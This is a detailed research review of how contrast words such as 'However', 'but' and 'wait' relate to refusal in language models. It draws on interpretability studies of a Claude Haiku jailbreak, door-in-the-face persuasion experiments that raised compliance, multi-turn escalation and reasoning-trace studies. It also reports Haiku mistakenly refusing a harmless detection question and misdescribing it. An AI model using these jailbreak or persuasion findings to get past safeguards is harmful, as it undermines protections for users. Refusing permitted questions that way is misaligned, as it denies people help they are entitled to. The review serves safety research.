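In the graph for "However", the harmful-request features and the new-sentence features together promote the word. By this point, Haiku's own sentence activates the harmful-request features. Another group of refusal features works against "However" and promotes "I", which would begin a direct refusal. Haiku therefore has two competing ways to word its refusal.

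The researchers set the new-sentence features to zero in two versions of the experiment, which differed in how they treated attention. In simplified form, the output of an attention head at position $t$ is

$$o(t) = \sum_{s \leq t} A(t,s)\, W_{OV}\, x(s)$$

where $x(s)$ is the model's activity at position $s$, $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from it, and $A(t,s)$ is the weight that the head gives to that position.

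In the first version, the researchers froze attention, keeping every weight $A(t,s)$ as it was in the original run, and Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. In the second version, they let the heads calculate new weights without the new-sentence features, and Haiku kept complying.

The new-sentence features therefore seem to influence both how Haiku words a refusal, by directly favouring "However", and whether it refuses at all, by changing attention. The second effect matters more for safety, but it does not appear in the attribution graph because the method treats the attention weights as fixed.

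It isn't clear what the heads do at the sentence boundary. Perhaps the start of a sentence makes them attend more to the earlier words that activated the harmful-request features, carrying that information to the position where Haiku produces its next word. Elsewhere in the study, Haiku often stored important information at punctuation marks and line breaks. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, features for possible rhymes were active at the line break before the second line. Haiku might also gather information about the text so far at a full stop, but Lindsey and colleagues did not establish this for the jailbreak.

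### Whether "However" causes the turn

In the frozen-attention experiment, Haiku still refused when it did not write "However". This is the best evidence that the word marks the switch from answering to refusing more than it causes it.

The experiment removed the connective but not the discourse relation. The first sentence leads a reader to expect instructions, and a refusal denies that expectation whether or not it begins with "However". In the Penn scheme, the relation would probably be Concession in both cases, with an explicit connective in one and an implicit connective in the other. So the experiment shows that Haiku could refuse without a contrast word, but it doesn't test whether Haiku could refuse when the refusal doesn't contrast with the preceding sentence.

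"However" could still make a refusal more likely once it is in the text, because every later word depends on it. The total chance of refusing at the boundary is

$$P(R) = P(H)\,P(R \mid H) + P(I)\,P(R \mid I) + P(O)\,P(R \mid O)$$

where $R$ is a refusal, $H$ and $I$ mean that the sentence begins with "However" or "I", and $O$ covers every other beginning. The experiment made $P(H)$ small, and "I" took its place. This says little about $P(R \mid H)$, and nothing about whether that probability is high because of the word itself or because Haiku was about to refuse anyway.

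A more direct test would start the model's new sentence with "However," "Also," or "Next," at the same boundary and compare how often it refused after each. If it refused equally often after all three, the connective itself would have little effect. If it refused after "However," but continued the instructions after "Next," the relation the word signals would be a likely cause, since all three leave the sentence open in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues do not report such a test.

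Wang and colleagues' examples from Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and larger model, also suggest that contrast words can reflect a change of course. Opus 4.5 used "That said" to turn away from an inserted opening that went against its usual preference, and "Actually though, wait" when the inserted text was part of its reasoning. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply and the user then asked for a final answer, the model gave its usual preference without a contrast word. Writers usually have to mark a reversal in the middle of a text, but not when they are giving a new answer.

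These are three selected examples, so they can't show how often each pattern occurs. Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position without identifying the text as foreign in 12% of trials when the text opened its reply, and in 28% when it was a complete earlier reply. This fits the idea that a new turn makes it easier to change position, but the user's request for a final answer may have encouraged the model to reconsider.

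### A refusal that misdescribed a harmless question

A reply that begins as a refusal can be just as hard to reverse. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another version of the jailbreak prompt. The user spelled out the weapon's name with spaces between the letters instead of hiding it in a puzzle, and Haiku refused immediately.

Surprisingly, features for making the weapon seemed to play no part in the graph for this refusal, and the word "make" had very little influence. This suggested that changing the word would not matter, so the researchers replaced it to make the user ask how to detect the weapon, which is harmless. Haiku still refused, saying it did not give advice about creating weapons, although the user had not asked for any. But it answered the same question when the weapon's name was hidden in the original puzzle.

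To find out why Haiku misdescribed the question, the researchers made a graph for the word "creating". By then Haiku had already written the beginning of a refusal. Features for the weapon combined with features for refusing, and together they promoted a harmful activity that Haiku might plausibly decline to help with. The researchers then suppressed each group strongly:

| Features suppressed | How the refusal continued |
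|---|---|
| Naming the weapon | It declined to help identify particular people or groups, a different harmful activity |
| Refusing | It described the user's question correctly, as being about detection |

Both results fit the proposed explanation. Without the weapon features, Haiku still named something it would normally refuse, but on another subject. It stayed on the subject without the refusal features, but its sentence no longer had to end with a harmful activity.

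The researchers concluded that "grammatical coherence cuts both ways", because the first words of a refusal pushed Haiku to continue refusing, just as the first words of an answer had pushed it to continue answering. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, because "I do not provide advice about detecting weapons" is grammatical. It is odd only in meaning, since Haiku doesn't normally refuse such questions. Having started to refuse, Haiku named something it would normally refuse, even though this misdescribed the user's question.

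This fits the minimal version of the commitment explanation, in which a model continues whatever its reply has begun. It also shows why a late "However" isn't always an improvement. In Anthropic's example of a mistaken refusal, Haiku's second sentence recommends contacting the police. If Haiku were equally able to reverse a mistaken refusal, it might instead write "However, you asked about detection" and help.

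The experiment doesn't explain why Haiku refused. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes. They suggest that the spaced letters may resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this. A plain question about detecting the weapon also produced a refusal when its name was spelled with spaces, so the spelling mattered. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

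The same update gives a reason to be careful with feature labels. Based on the example texts published with the graph, some features seem to be specifically about making the weapon. When the researchers tried more varied text, they found that one of these features was also active on usernames, emoji and a question about slang. The published examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow, while the researchers had labeled the features using a different, internal dataset. The account of "However" also depends on feature labels, although the experiments on Haiku's replies provide some independent support.

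### Tracing the missing attention computation

Four months after the original study, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to explain attention weights. A head first gives each earlier position a score, and positions with higher scores receive more weight. The researchers broke the score into contributions from pairs of features:

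$$S(t,s) = \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the current position, $a_j(s)$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the earlier one, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions that represent them in the model. The head's matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which pairs attract attention. A pair with a positive contribution makes the head attend more to the earlier position.

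This method could help explain why Haiku turns to refusal. Researchers could use it to check whether new-sentence features at the full stop interact with features for making the weapon on the preceding words. If that interaction makes some attention heads attend to those words, suppressing it in those heads alone should stop the refusal. Kamath and colleagues tried the method on several of Haiku's other behaviours, such as repeating a name and answering multiple-choice questions, but not on the jailbreak.

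The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) studied a behaviour closer to refusal in Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. Features marking the correct answer were usually still more active on the right option, so a failure to identify it does not fully explain the drop. A feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interfered with the attention heads that normally select the answer. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93%.

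So refusal-related features can change what Haiku does by changing its attention, which makes the proposed explanation of the jailbreak more plausible. But in the multiple-choice questions, a refusal feature keeps the heads from attending to the correct answer, whereas new-sentence features in the jailbreak seem to help a refusal begin. Nobody has identified the heads involved in the jailbreak.

### One prompt and one older model

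Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are. They leave open whether punctuation generally helps jailbroken models correct themselves.

Nobody seems to have repeated the "However" experiment on a newer model, but researchers have improved the tools. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduces another method for explaining why attention heads attend where they do. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) builds graphs for several words of a reply and merges them into one. This would help with a reply that changes course, because a graph for a single word can easily miss how the change developed. *Transcoder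 Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies attribution graphs to the contrast word "Wait" in a model's reasoning and traces it mainly to features that promote backtracking.

Researchers have also used attribution graphs to study other jailbreaks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) measured how much an attack changed the paths through a model's graph. In the first six layers, this measure correlated moderately (0.46) with the attack's success. It became less reliable when the researchers included deeper layers that their imitation of the model reproduced poorly. Anyone repeating the Haiku analysis on an open model would face the same problem, since a poor imitation could hide the features that matter at a sentence boundary.

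Other models may have less opportunity to recover late in a reply. Kwon restored a signal for harm in a small Qwen model that had begun to comply. Refusal returned in 42% of cases when the signal covered the first half of a short stretch of the reply, but in only 6% when it covered the second half. The model wrote only 18 tokens in that stretch, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen at the next sentence.

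A replication on a current model might need a different prompt. Haiku wrote the hidden word before combining it with the request, and the user had told it not to reason first. Many current models reason before they reply, so they could solve the puzzle and recognise the harm before starting to answer.

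## Requests that follow an earlier answer or refusal

When Haiku wrote "However", it marked a contrast with its own previous sentence. In a conversation, such relations can also connect one turn to another. After a refusal, a user can repeat the request, explain it, object or ask for less, and the model has to interpret the new message in light of the earlier ones.

Psychologists use the term "door in the face" for a persuasion technique in which the requester asks for something so large that the other person refuses, then asks for the smaller thing they really wanted. In a 1975 field experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine commercial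 models.

### A large request, then a smaller one

The main experiment has 60 items built from one template. In each, the small request asks for a single negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. The large request adds three demands: rank every agency on the same point, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed. No "then" or "but" links the small request to the refusal.

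These requests are not dangerous. When models decline them, they do so mostly because any answer would be a guess, so the experiment is about refusal in general more than refusal of harmful requests.

Every conversation ended with the small request, and only the turn before it varied. In one condition, there was no earlier turn. In another, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer. In the other two, the model first received a large request it was expected to refuse, which either came from an unrelated item or was the larger version of the small request.

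Jordan ran each item ten times per condition, giving 600 conversations per model and condition. Two judge models from other companies labelled the final reply without seeing the earlier turns, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labelled it that way. A human annotator checked 100 replies and agreed with the judges on 91% of those where the two judges agreed.

Jordan kept only items that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. This selection could have made compliance seem to increase later, but Jordan avoided the problem by measuring the compliance rate for direct requests again in the main experiment.

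### Compliance after each kind of first turn

The effect of the technique on a model is the average difference between two compliance rates for the same item:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\left(p_i^{\text{related refusal}} - p_i^{\text{direct}}\right)$$

The table gives the share of small requests that each model complied with, and $\Delta$ in percentage points.

| Model | Asked directly | After a related harmless answer | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal | $\Delta$ |
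|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
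| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate comparison of 16,200 conversations, which used the same nine models and 60 items. That comparison also repeated two of the other conditions, and the rates were within about two points of those in the table.

The technique worked on four Anthropic models but had the opposite effect on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with similar shares of direct requests, but the technique shifted their compliance rates by large amounts in opposite directions, so the starting rate doesn't explain why the effect differs between models.

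All nine models complied more often after a related refusal than after a harmless answer or an unrelated refusal. The difference between related and unrelated refusals ranged from 0.7 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 in Sonnet 5, and was statistically clear in seven models. The harmless answer lowered compliance in every model, by 17.8 points on average.

According to Jordan's summary, an unrelated refusal lowered compliance in seven models and raised it in two, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. In the detailed results, the drop is clear in only five models. Sonnet 5's drop of 6.5 points could be chance, and Opus 4.8 barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.7% in that comparison. An unrelated refusal also wasn't consistently better or worse than a harmless answer.

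The technique usually has a modest effect on people. The reviews that Jordan cites found correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15, and the effect can reverse if a different person makes the second request. People who recognise the technique can also lose trust in the requester. Jordan doubts that recognition explains why the technique backfired on some models, because none of the 5,400 final replies after a related first request mentioned a persuasion tactic. But a model could notice a tactic without mentioning it in the reply. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up" in models' reasoning.

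### Opus 5 often answered part of the larger request

The largest gain in the table is also the hardest to interpret, because Opus 5 often didn't refuse the large request outright. Both judges counted its first reply as a plain refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. Of the 15 first replies Jordan read, seven were full refusals and four contained the entire ranking.

Opus 5 complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after plainly refusing the larger one, and at least 97% of the time otherwise. More than 60% of its compliant replies came from conversations in which it had not plainly refused. If the model has already ranked the agencies, it only has to repeat part of that answer when asked for one pick.

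This doesn't remove the whole effect. When Jordan kept only the conversations with plain refusals and compared them with direct requests for the same items, the gain was 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every conversation has equal weight. These figures are less reliable than the main one because Jordan selected the conversations by what the model did in them. The gains in Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are smaller but depend little on which conversations are included. These models refused at least 86% of the large requests, and leaving out the remaining conversations changed their results by half a point at most.

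### Retreat or shared topic

Jordan calls the advantage of a related refusal over an unrelated one a premium for the concession. But besides being larger than the unrelated request, the related one concerns the same institutions and accusation as the small request and shares most of its words. The models might be responding to the retreat to a smaller request, or just to the shared topic.

A useful control would be a request on the same topic that the model also refuses but that isn't a larger version of the final request. For the advertising agencies, it could be a request for a fake customer complaint. If the model then complied with the final request as often as it does after refusing the ranking, its compliance could be explained without assuming that it recognises a retreat to a smaller request.

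Jordan names a different missing control, an unrelated harmless question. The harmless question in the experiment was always on the topic of the small request, while the unrelated first turn was always a large request meant to draw a refusal. Without the fourth combination, one can't separate the cost of changing the subject from the cost of having refused. It would also help with the question of retreat, through this comparison:

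$$\left(p_{\text{related refusal}} - p_{\text{unrelated refusal}}\right) - \left(p_{\text{related answer}} - p_{\text{unrelated answer}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the advantage of a shared topic after a refusal, and the second is that advantage after an answer. If only the shared topic mattered, the two should be about equal. The last term is the only one missing.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on shared topics in *Old Habits Die Hard*, where they examined whether a refusal makes another more likely in the next turn. They gave three open models long conversations of questions from two refusal test sets, ordered so that each resembled the one before. Their figures imply that a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after an answer on one set, and 59 points on the other. When they shuffled the questions, the differences fell to 9 and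 4 points.

Much of this apparent carryover may come from similarity between the questions rather than from the conversation. Similar questions tend to be about equally objectionable, so a model that considered only the latest question would also produce runs of refusals. Simhi and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing conversations with the same question but different outcomes in the previous turn. They did this only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the differences were about 17 and 5 points.

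In Jordan's experiment, compliance with the small request was higher after a related refusal. If a shared topic were enough to make refusals carry over, compliance should have been lower. This suggests that the topic alone isn't responsible, but the evidence isn't strong because the two studies also disagree about unrelated refusals. Those refusals had little influence in the shuffled conversations, but in Jordan's experiment they cut Haiku 4.5's compliance from about 30% to almost nothing.

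Another possibility is that the small request accepts an offer the model made when it refused the large one, as when a user asks for one name after the model has offered to name one agency. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of large requests with an offer of something else, and Haiku 4.5 ended 66.2% that way. In a smaller analysis of other requests, those that matched such an offer succeeded much more often, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the kind of request and whether the model had actually refused the first one. To test this explanation, Jordan proposes giving models the same refusal with and without an offer.

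An even simpler test would change only the connective and keep the earlier turns the same. "Then which one agency is the worst?" presents the question as a retreat from the ranking, while "Also, which one agency is the worst?" presents it as an additional question. Jordan didn't vary the connective in this way, so the experiment shows that an earlier refusal matters but not that presenting the next question as a retreat does.

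### Why a harmless question lowered compliance

It is surprising that a question about advertising agencies' services makes a model less willing to criticise an agency, because gradual escalation over several turns has generally made models more willing to comply. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that such escalation raised the harmfulness of replies in all three models tested.

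Meincke and colleagues first asked for restricted technical information that the models readily gave, then for a more objectionable example of the same kind. Average compliance across Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 47% to 83%. Jordan's experiment also tested these three models, but there a harmless first question lowered their compliance.

This difference may arise because a model tends to continue in the manner of its first answer. In the persuasion experiment, the model had already done the kind of thing the second request asked for, so this tendency would increase compliance. In Jordan's, it had given a neutral, factual answer before being asked for an unsupported opinion, so the same tendency would reduce compliance. An agreeing phrase at the start of a reply similarly encourages the model to go on helping. Jordan could test this explanation by starting with a harmless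 opinion question, such as which agency has the best logo. If the explanation is right, compliance should not fall.

But the two studies differ in other ways. Meincke and colleagues requested information that could cause real harm, and Jordan notes that their only judge model, GPT-5 mini, was also one of the models they tested.

A harmless first turn doesn't always lower compliance. Jordan found no drop, and perhaps a slight rise, for refused requests from public test sets. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a similarly small change inside a model, where a signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless question on a related topic came first. The large drop seems specific to the opinion questions, which fits the idea that a factual exchange makes an opinion less likely.

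Longer conversations may work differently, because the model has more of its own earlier text to build on. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that a Llama model's internal activity during a harmful final reply tended to look more harmless as they included more of the preceding conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a model's replies kept getting less safe even while the simulated user's messages became safer. The latest message therefore can't be the only influence, though the experiment doesn't show that the earlier conversation explains the whole decline.

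### Requests for something usable

Opinions about advertising agencies are far from what refusal training mainly targets, so Jordan ran a second experiment on six of the models with requests from ten public test sets. Each model received requests that it had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which gave 399 model-request pairs. Jordan left out the most harmful group of requests.

The technique produced no clear gain in any model. Opus 5's compliance was 13.3 points lower after the larger request than after a direct request, but this could be chance, since there were only 30 requests with one attempt at each. In conversations where the model refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16.0 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.0 in Gemini 3 Flash.

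In most of these requests, users asked for something they could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan suggests that this matters because retreating to a lesser request helps only if the first refusal doesn't already cover it. For example, after replying that it can't rank agencies objectively, a model can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but after declining to write a deceptive message, it would contradict itself by writing a shorter one.

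This extends the commitment explanation to two turns and would explain why the same model can react in opposite ways to a smaller request. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped giving opinions after any first turn, so Jordan treats the kind of request and the model family as separate factors.

To see how much the kind of request matters, Jordan had 265 of the requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied with 263 of them in all four direct attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 29. Jordan did not test rewrites that still asked for usable content, so some of the increase could come from the new wording. But an effect this large suggests that what a user asks for can matter much more than how the request relates to the previous turn.

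### Explaining, repeating and objecting

Users also have reasons other than persuasion to continue after a refusal. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. They used 398 such requests to simulate conversations with 14 models, with types of follow-up based on a theory of how speakers negotiate in conversation. For each request, they used a checklist, averaging 18 items, to measure how much of the harmless information the user needed was in each reply.

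The table shows how each type of follow-up changed that share, compared with the model's average.

| What the user does next | Change in information given |
|---|---|
| Explains the harmless purpose | +16.4 points |
| Asks again and includes the purpose | +14.9 points |
| Moves to a related subtopic | +8.6 points |
| Challenges the refusal without adding information | −7.1 points |
| Hesitates, as in "Hmm, let me think" | −14.9 points |
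| Acknowledges the reply, as in "I see, okay" | −16.1 points |

Of these follow-ups, an objection is the closest to a contrast with the refusal. The explanation based on discourse relations predicts that a contrast after a refusal should make help more likely, but objections reduced the help that the models gave. The information in a follow-up probably matters more here than its relation to the refusal, because an objection gives the model no new reason to help, while an explanation of the user's purpose does. Separating the two effects would require giving the same purpose in every follow-up and changing only how it connects to the refusal.

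Zheng and colleagues interpret the low scores after hesitation as a sign that models become more suspicious of users who pause. A simpler explanation is that "Hmm, let me think" doesn't ask for anything, so there is little reason to provide more information.

They also found that a firm first refusal gave no lasting protection. Once the user had explained the purpose, conversations that began with a refusal reached about the same level of harm as those that began with a helpful answer. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase is inevitable, because the measure uses the worst reply and a longer conversation contains more replies. That can't account for the difference between the two models, since both went through the same planned sequences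 of follow-ups.

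## "Wait" and "but" in the reasoning of models

After a refusal, a user can offer the model a new reason to help. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so it can come up with such a reason itself. A sentence like "But the user may be a nurse" could turn a planned refusal into an answer, and "But this could hurt someone" could do the opposite.

"Wait" is even more typical of this text. It isn't a connective in the Penn scheme, and neither are "well" and "anyway". But what follows it often contrasts with what came before, so a model that writes "wait" may be about to change course.

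### "Wait" in maths and science problems

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied such words in several open reasoning models. They used two sets of maths problems and one of science questions, so none of their results concern refusals. They looked at each point where a model had just written a blank line and averaged the probabilities it gave to possible next words. In R1-32B, a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, "Wait" averaged 25.8% when the final answer was wrong and 15.4% when it was right. "But" was also more likely when the answer was wrong (7.2% against 3.7%), while "Therefore" was less likely (1.6% against 4.1%). A model that is stuck has more reason to reconsider, so these results don't mean that "wait" causes mistakes.

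The researchers also cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer from what it had so far, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising steadily. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", in which the model reopens the question, and one after it a "recall", in which the model checks an answer it has already settled on. The wording can be almost the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the model is still undecided.

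A rethink "wait" by definition comes before a jump in the probability of the correct answer, so its position can't show that it caused the jump. Comparing two models also suggests that a model can write the word without rethinking. The model s1.1-32B learned from about 1,000 examples of reasoning, and R1-32B from about 800,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but those in R1-32B were about four times as likely to be followed by a large jump.

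In a more direct test, Hwang and colleagues stopped the models from writing certain words. Blocking the group that included "wait" and "but" lowered R1-32B's accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%, while blocking the group that included "therefore" lowered it only to 80.2%. Blocking the "wait" group slightly raised s1.1-32B's accuracy, from 70.2% to 71.2%. Adding "Wait" doesn't reliably help either. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that when "Wait" was appended each time a model tried to finish, its reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 and its accuracy fell.

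### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

The same approach works for refusals if one measures the chance of a refusal at each point instead of the chance of a correct answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with open models. A judge model scored each final reply by

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

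where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, convincing answer to a harmful request scores 1.

They first checked whether the reasoning affects the outcome. Each of four models reasoned about each of 2,446 prompts five times and wrote five replies from each piece of reasoning. If the reasoning matters, replies that share it should be more alike than replies that share only the prompt. When replies shared the reasoning too, the average standard deviation of their scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

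Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because the second figure comes from smaller groups. If one reply in 25 scores 1 at random and the others score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages only 0.08 over the five groups of five. A drop by half is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But chance can't plausibly explain GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop, or the many prompts where one piece of reasoning always led to refusal and another always led to compliance.

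For the sentence-by-sentence test, Yamaguchi and colleagues used 32 prompts of this last kind for each of two models. Each prompt's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall (the maximum is 0.5) but at most 0.03 on average once the reasoning was fixed. The researchers gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence of its earlier reasoning, then with the first two sentences, and so on. From each starting point, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and the reply ten times. The outcome is settled at the point where the ten scores stop varying.

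In the Llama model, the variation dropped sharply near the beginning, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually throughout the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the Llama model imitates the form of deliberation without all of its function because it learned from another model's text. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since each model had its own set. The examples printed for the Llama model are plainly harmful requests, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are mostly borderline requests, which involve more considerations.

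### Which opening sentences lead to refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the opening sentence on its own by supplying it to the Llama model and having the model complete the text 15 times. For one prompt, the average score was 0.98 when the opening had the form "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might…" and 0.00 when it had the form "Okay, so someone is asking me how to…".

The 28 printed openings, from six prompts, follow a fairly regular pattern. In eleven, the model treats the prompt as a question or request from someone else, and these all scored 0.11 or less. In another 13, it takes up the task as its own, and these scored between 0.32 and 0.99. The remaining four mention helping or teaching someone and scored between 0.00 and 0.39. A second model that had learned from R1 gave broadly similar results with the same sentences.

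None of the 28 openings contains "wait", "but" or "however". Every one begins with "Okay" or "Alright", and in 27 the next word is "so". These words hardly vary, so they can't explain why some openings led to refusal and others to compliance. The openings do differ in whether they present the request as something to judge or as a problem to solve. This fits the minimal version of the commitment explanation.

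However, this test can't rule out an effect of contrast later on, because an opening sentence has no earlier reasoning to contrast with. The resampling method comes from work on mathematics, where, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note, sentences that plan or backtrack had the most influence. One would expect to find "wait" in sentences that backtrack. GPT-OSS-20B is the obvious model to check for such an effect on refusal, because its outcome stayed open for longer, but the published results don't identify the later sentences that shifted the outcome.

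### Predicting refusal before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that they could often predict whether a model would refuse from its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. They tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a simple classifier on this activity to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal.

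They report two measures of how well this works:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refusal}} > s_{\text{compliance}})$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of refusals predicted} + \text{share of compliances predicted}\right)$$

AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance. Balanced accuracy measures yes-or-no predictions and gives refusals and compliances equal weight, however rare either is. On both measures, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76% to about 88%, so the classifier still made many mistakes on some models. The abstract gives only the top of that range.

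Whether the model began with "Okay" or "We" predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal activity. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end.

### How both results can be true

It may seem that a refusal can't depend on the first sentence of the reasoning if it is predictable before that sentence. But the two studies ask about different kinds of variation. Let $R$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $x$ be the prompt. Then

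$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}\left(E[R \mid x]\right) + E\left[\text{Var}(R \mid x)\right]$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, since a model almost always refuses some prompts and rarely refuses others. The second comes from differences between runs on the same prompt. Ri and colleagues' classifier used thousands of prompts with one reply to each, so it could do well by separating prompts the model usually refuses from prompts the model usually answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts where the second term is unusually large.

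On those prompts, the classifier should have little information for predicting the outcome. A model's activity at the end of a prompt is the same in every run, so it can't be used to tell which runs will end in refusal. At the first token of the reasoning, the activity differs between runs only if the token does. For most prompts, then, the request largely determines whether the model refuses, and for a minority the model's first few sentences do. GPT-OSS-20B's low standard deviation of 0.045 across all prompts suggests that this minority is small, at least for that model.

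Ri and colleagues also tested how strongly the beginning of the reasoning determines the final reply. They cut each piece of reasoning after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final replies from each cut. They measured the variation among the replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals, so it is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the variation averaged less than 0.2, which is about what a 95-to-5 split would give. The reply the model would give at that point is therefore largely predictable. However, the model seems to have replied directly from each cut without continuing its reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out that the remaining 80% could have changed the reply.

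### Changes of stance in the text

The same study comes closest to testing contrast inside the reasoning. Ri and colleagues had three large models label each sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. A change from one leaning to the other is a contrast in the broad sense, even if the text doesn't contain "but". Depending on the model, between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning had at least one such change.

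They then sampled 100 replies from just before each change and 100 from just after it, and calculated

$$\Delta q = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals and $s$ is $+1$ for a change towards refusal and $-1$ for a change towards compliance. A positive value means that the replies moved the same way as the text. In 71% to 92% of cases, the share of refusals didn't change by a statistically significant amount. When it did, it moved in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time.

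About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the replies already agreed. Some of these could have little effect, since a turn towards refusal can barely raise a refusal rate that is already 98%. They resemble the recall "wait" in a maths problem, where the reasoning returns to something already settled. A smaller number of changes did have an effect, so a contrast in the reasoning can sometimes alter the decision. Ri and colleagues didn't sort the changes by wording, so it is unknown whether those marked with "but" or "wait" had more effect than unmarked ones.

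A contrast can also steer a model towards either refusing or complying. Mao, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, describe reasoning in which a model recognises that a request is harmful and later overrides that judgment. In such reasoning, "but" could introduce the excuse for helping. The sentence-labelling rule in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes account of this problem. A sentence that calls a request illegal or harmful counts as safety-aware only if it also turns away from helping.

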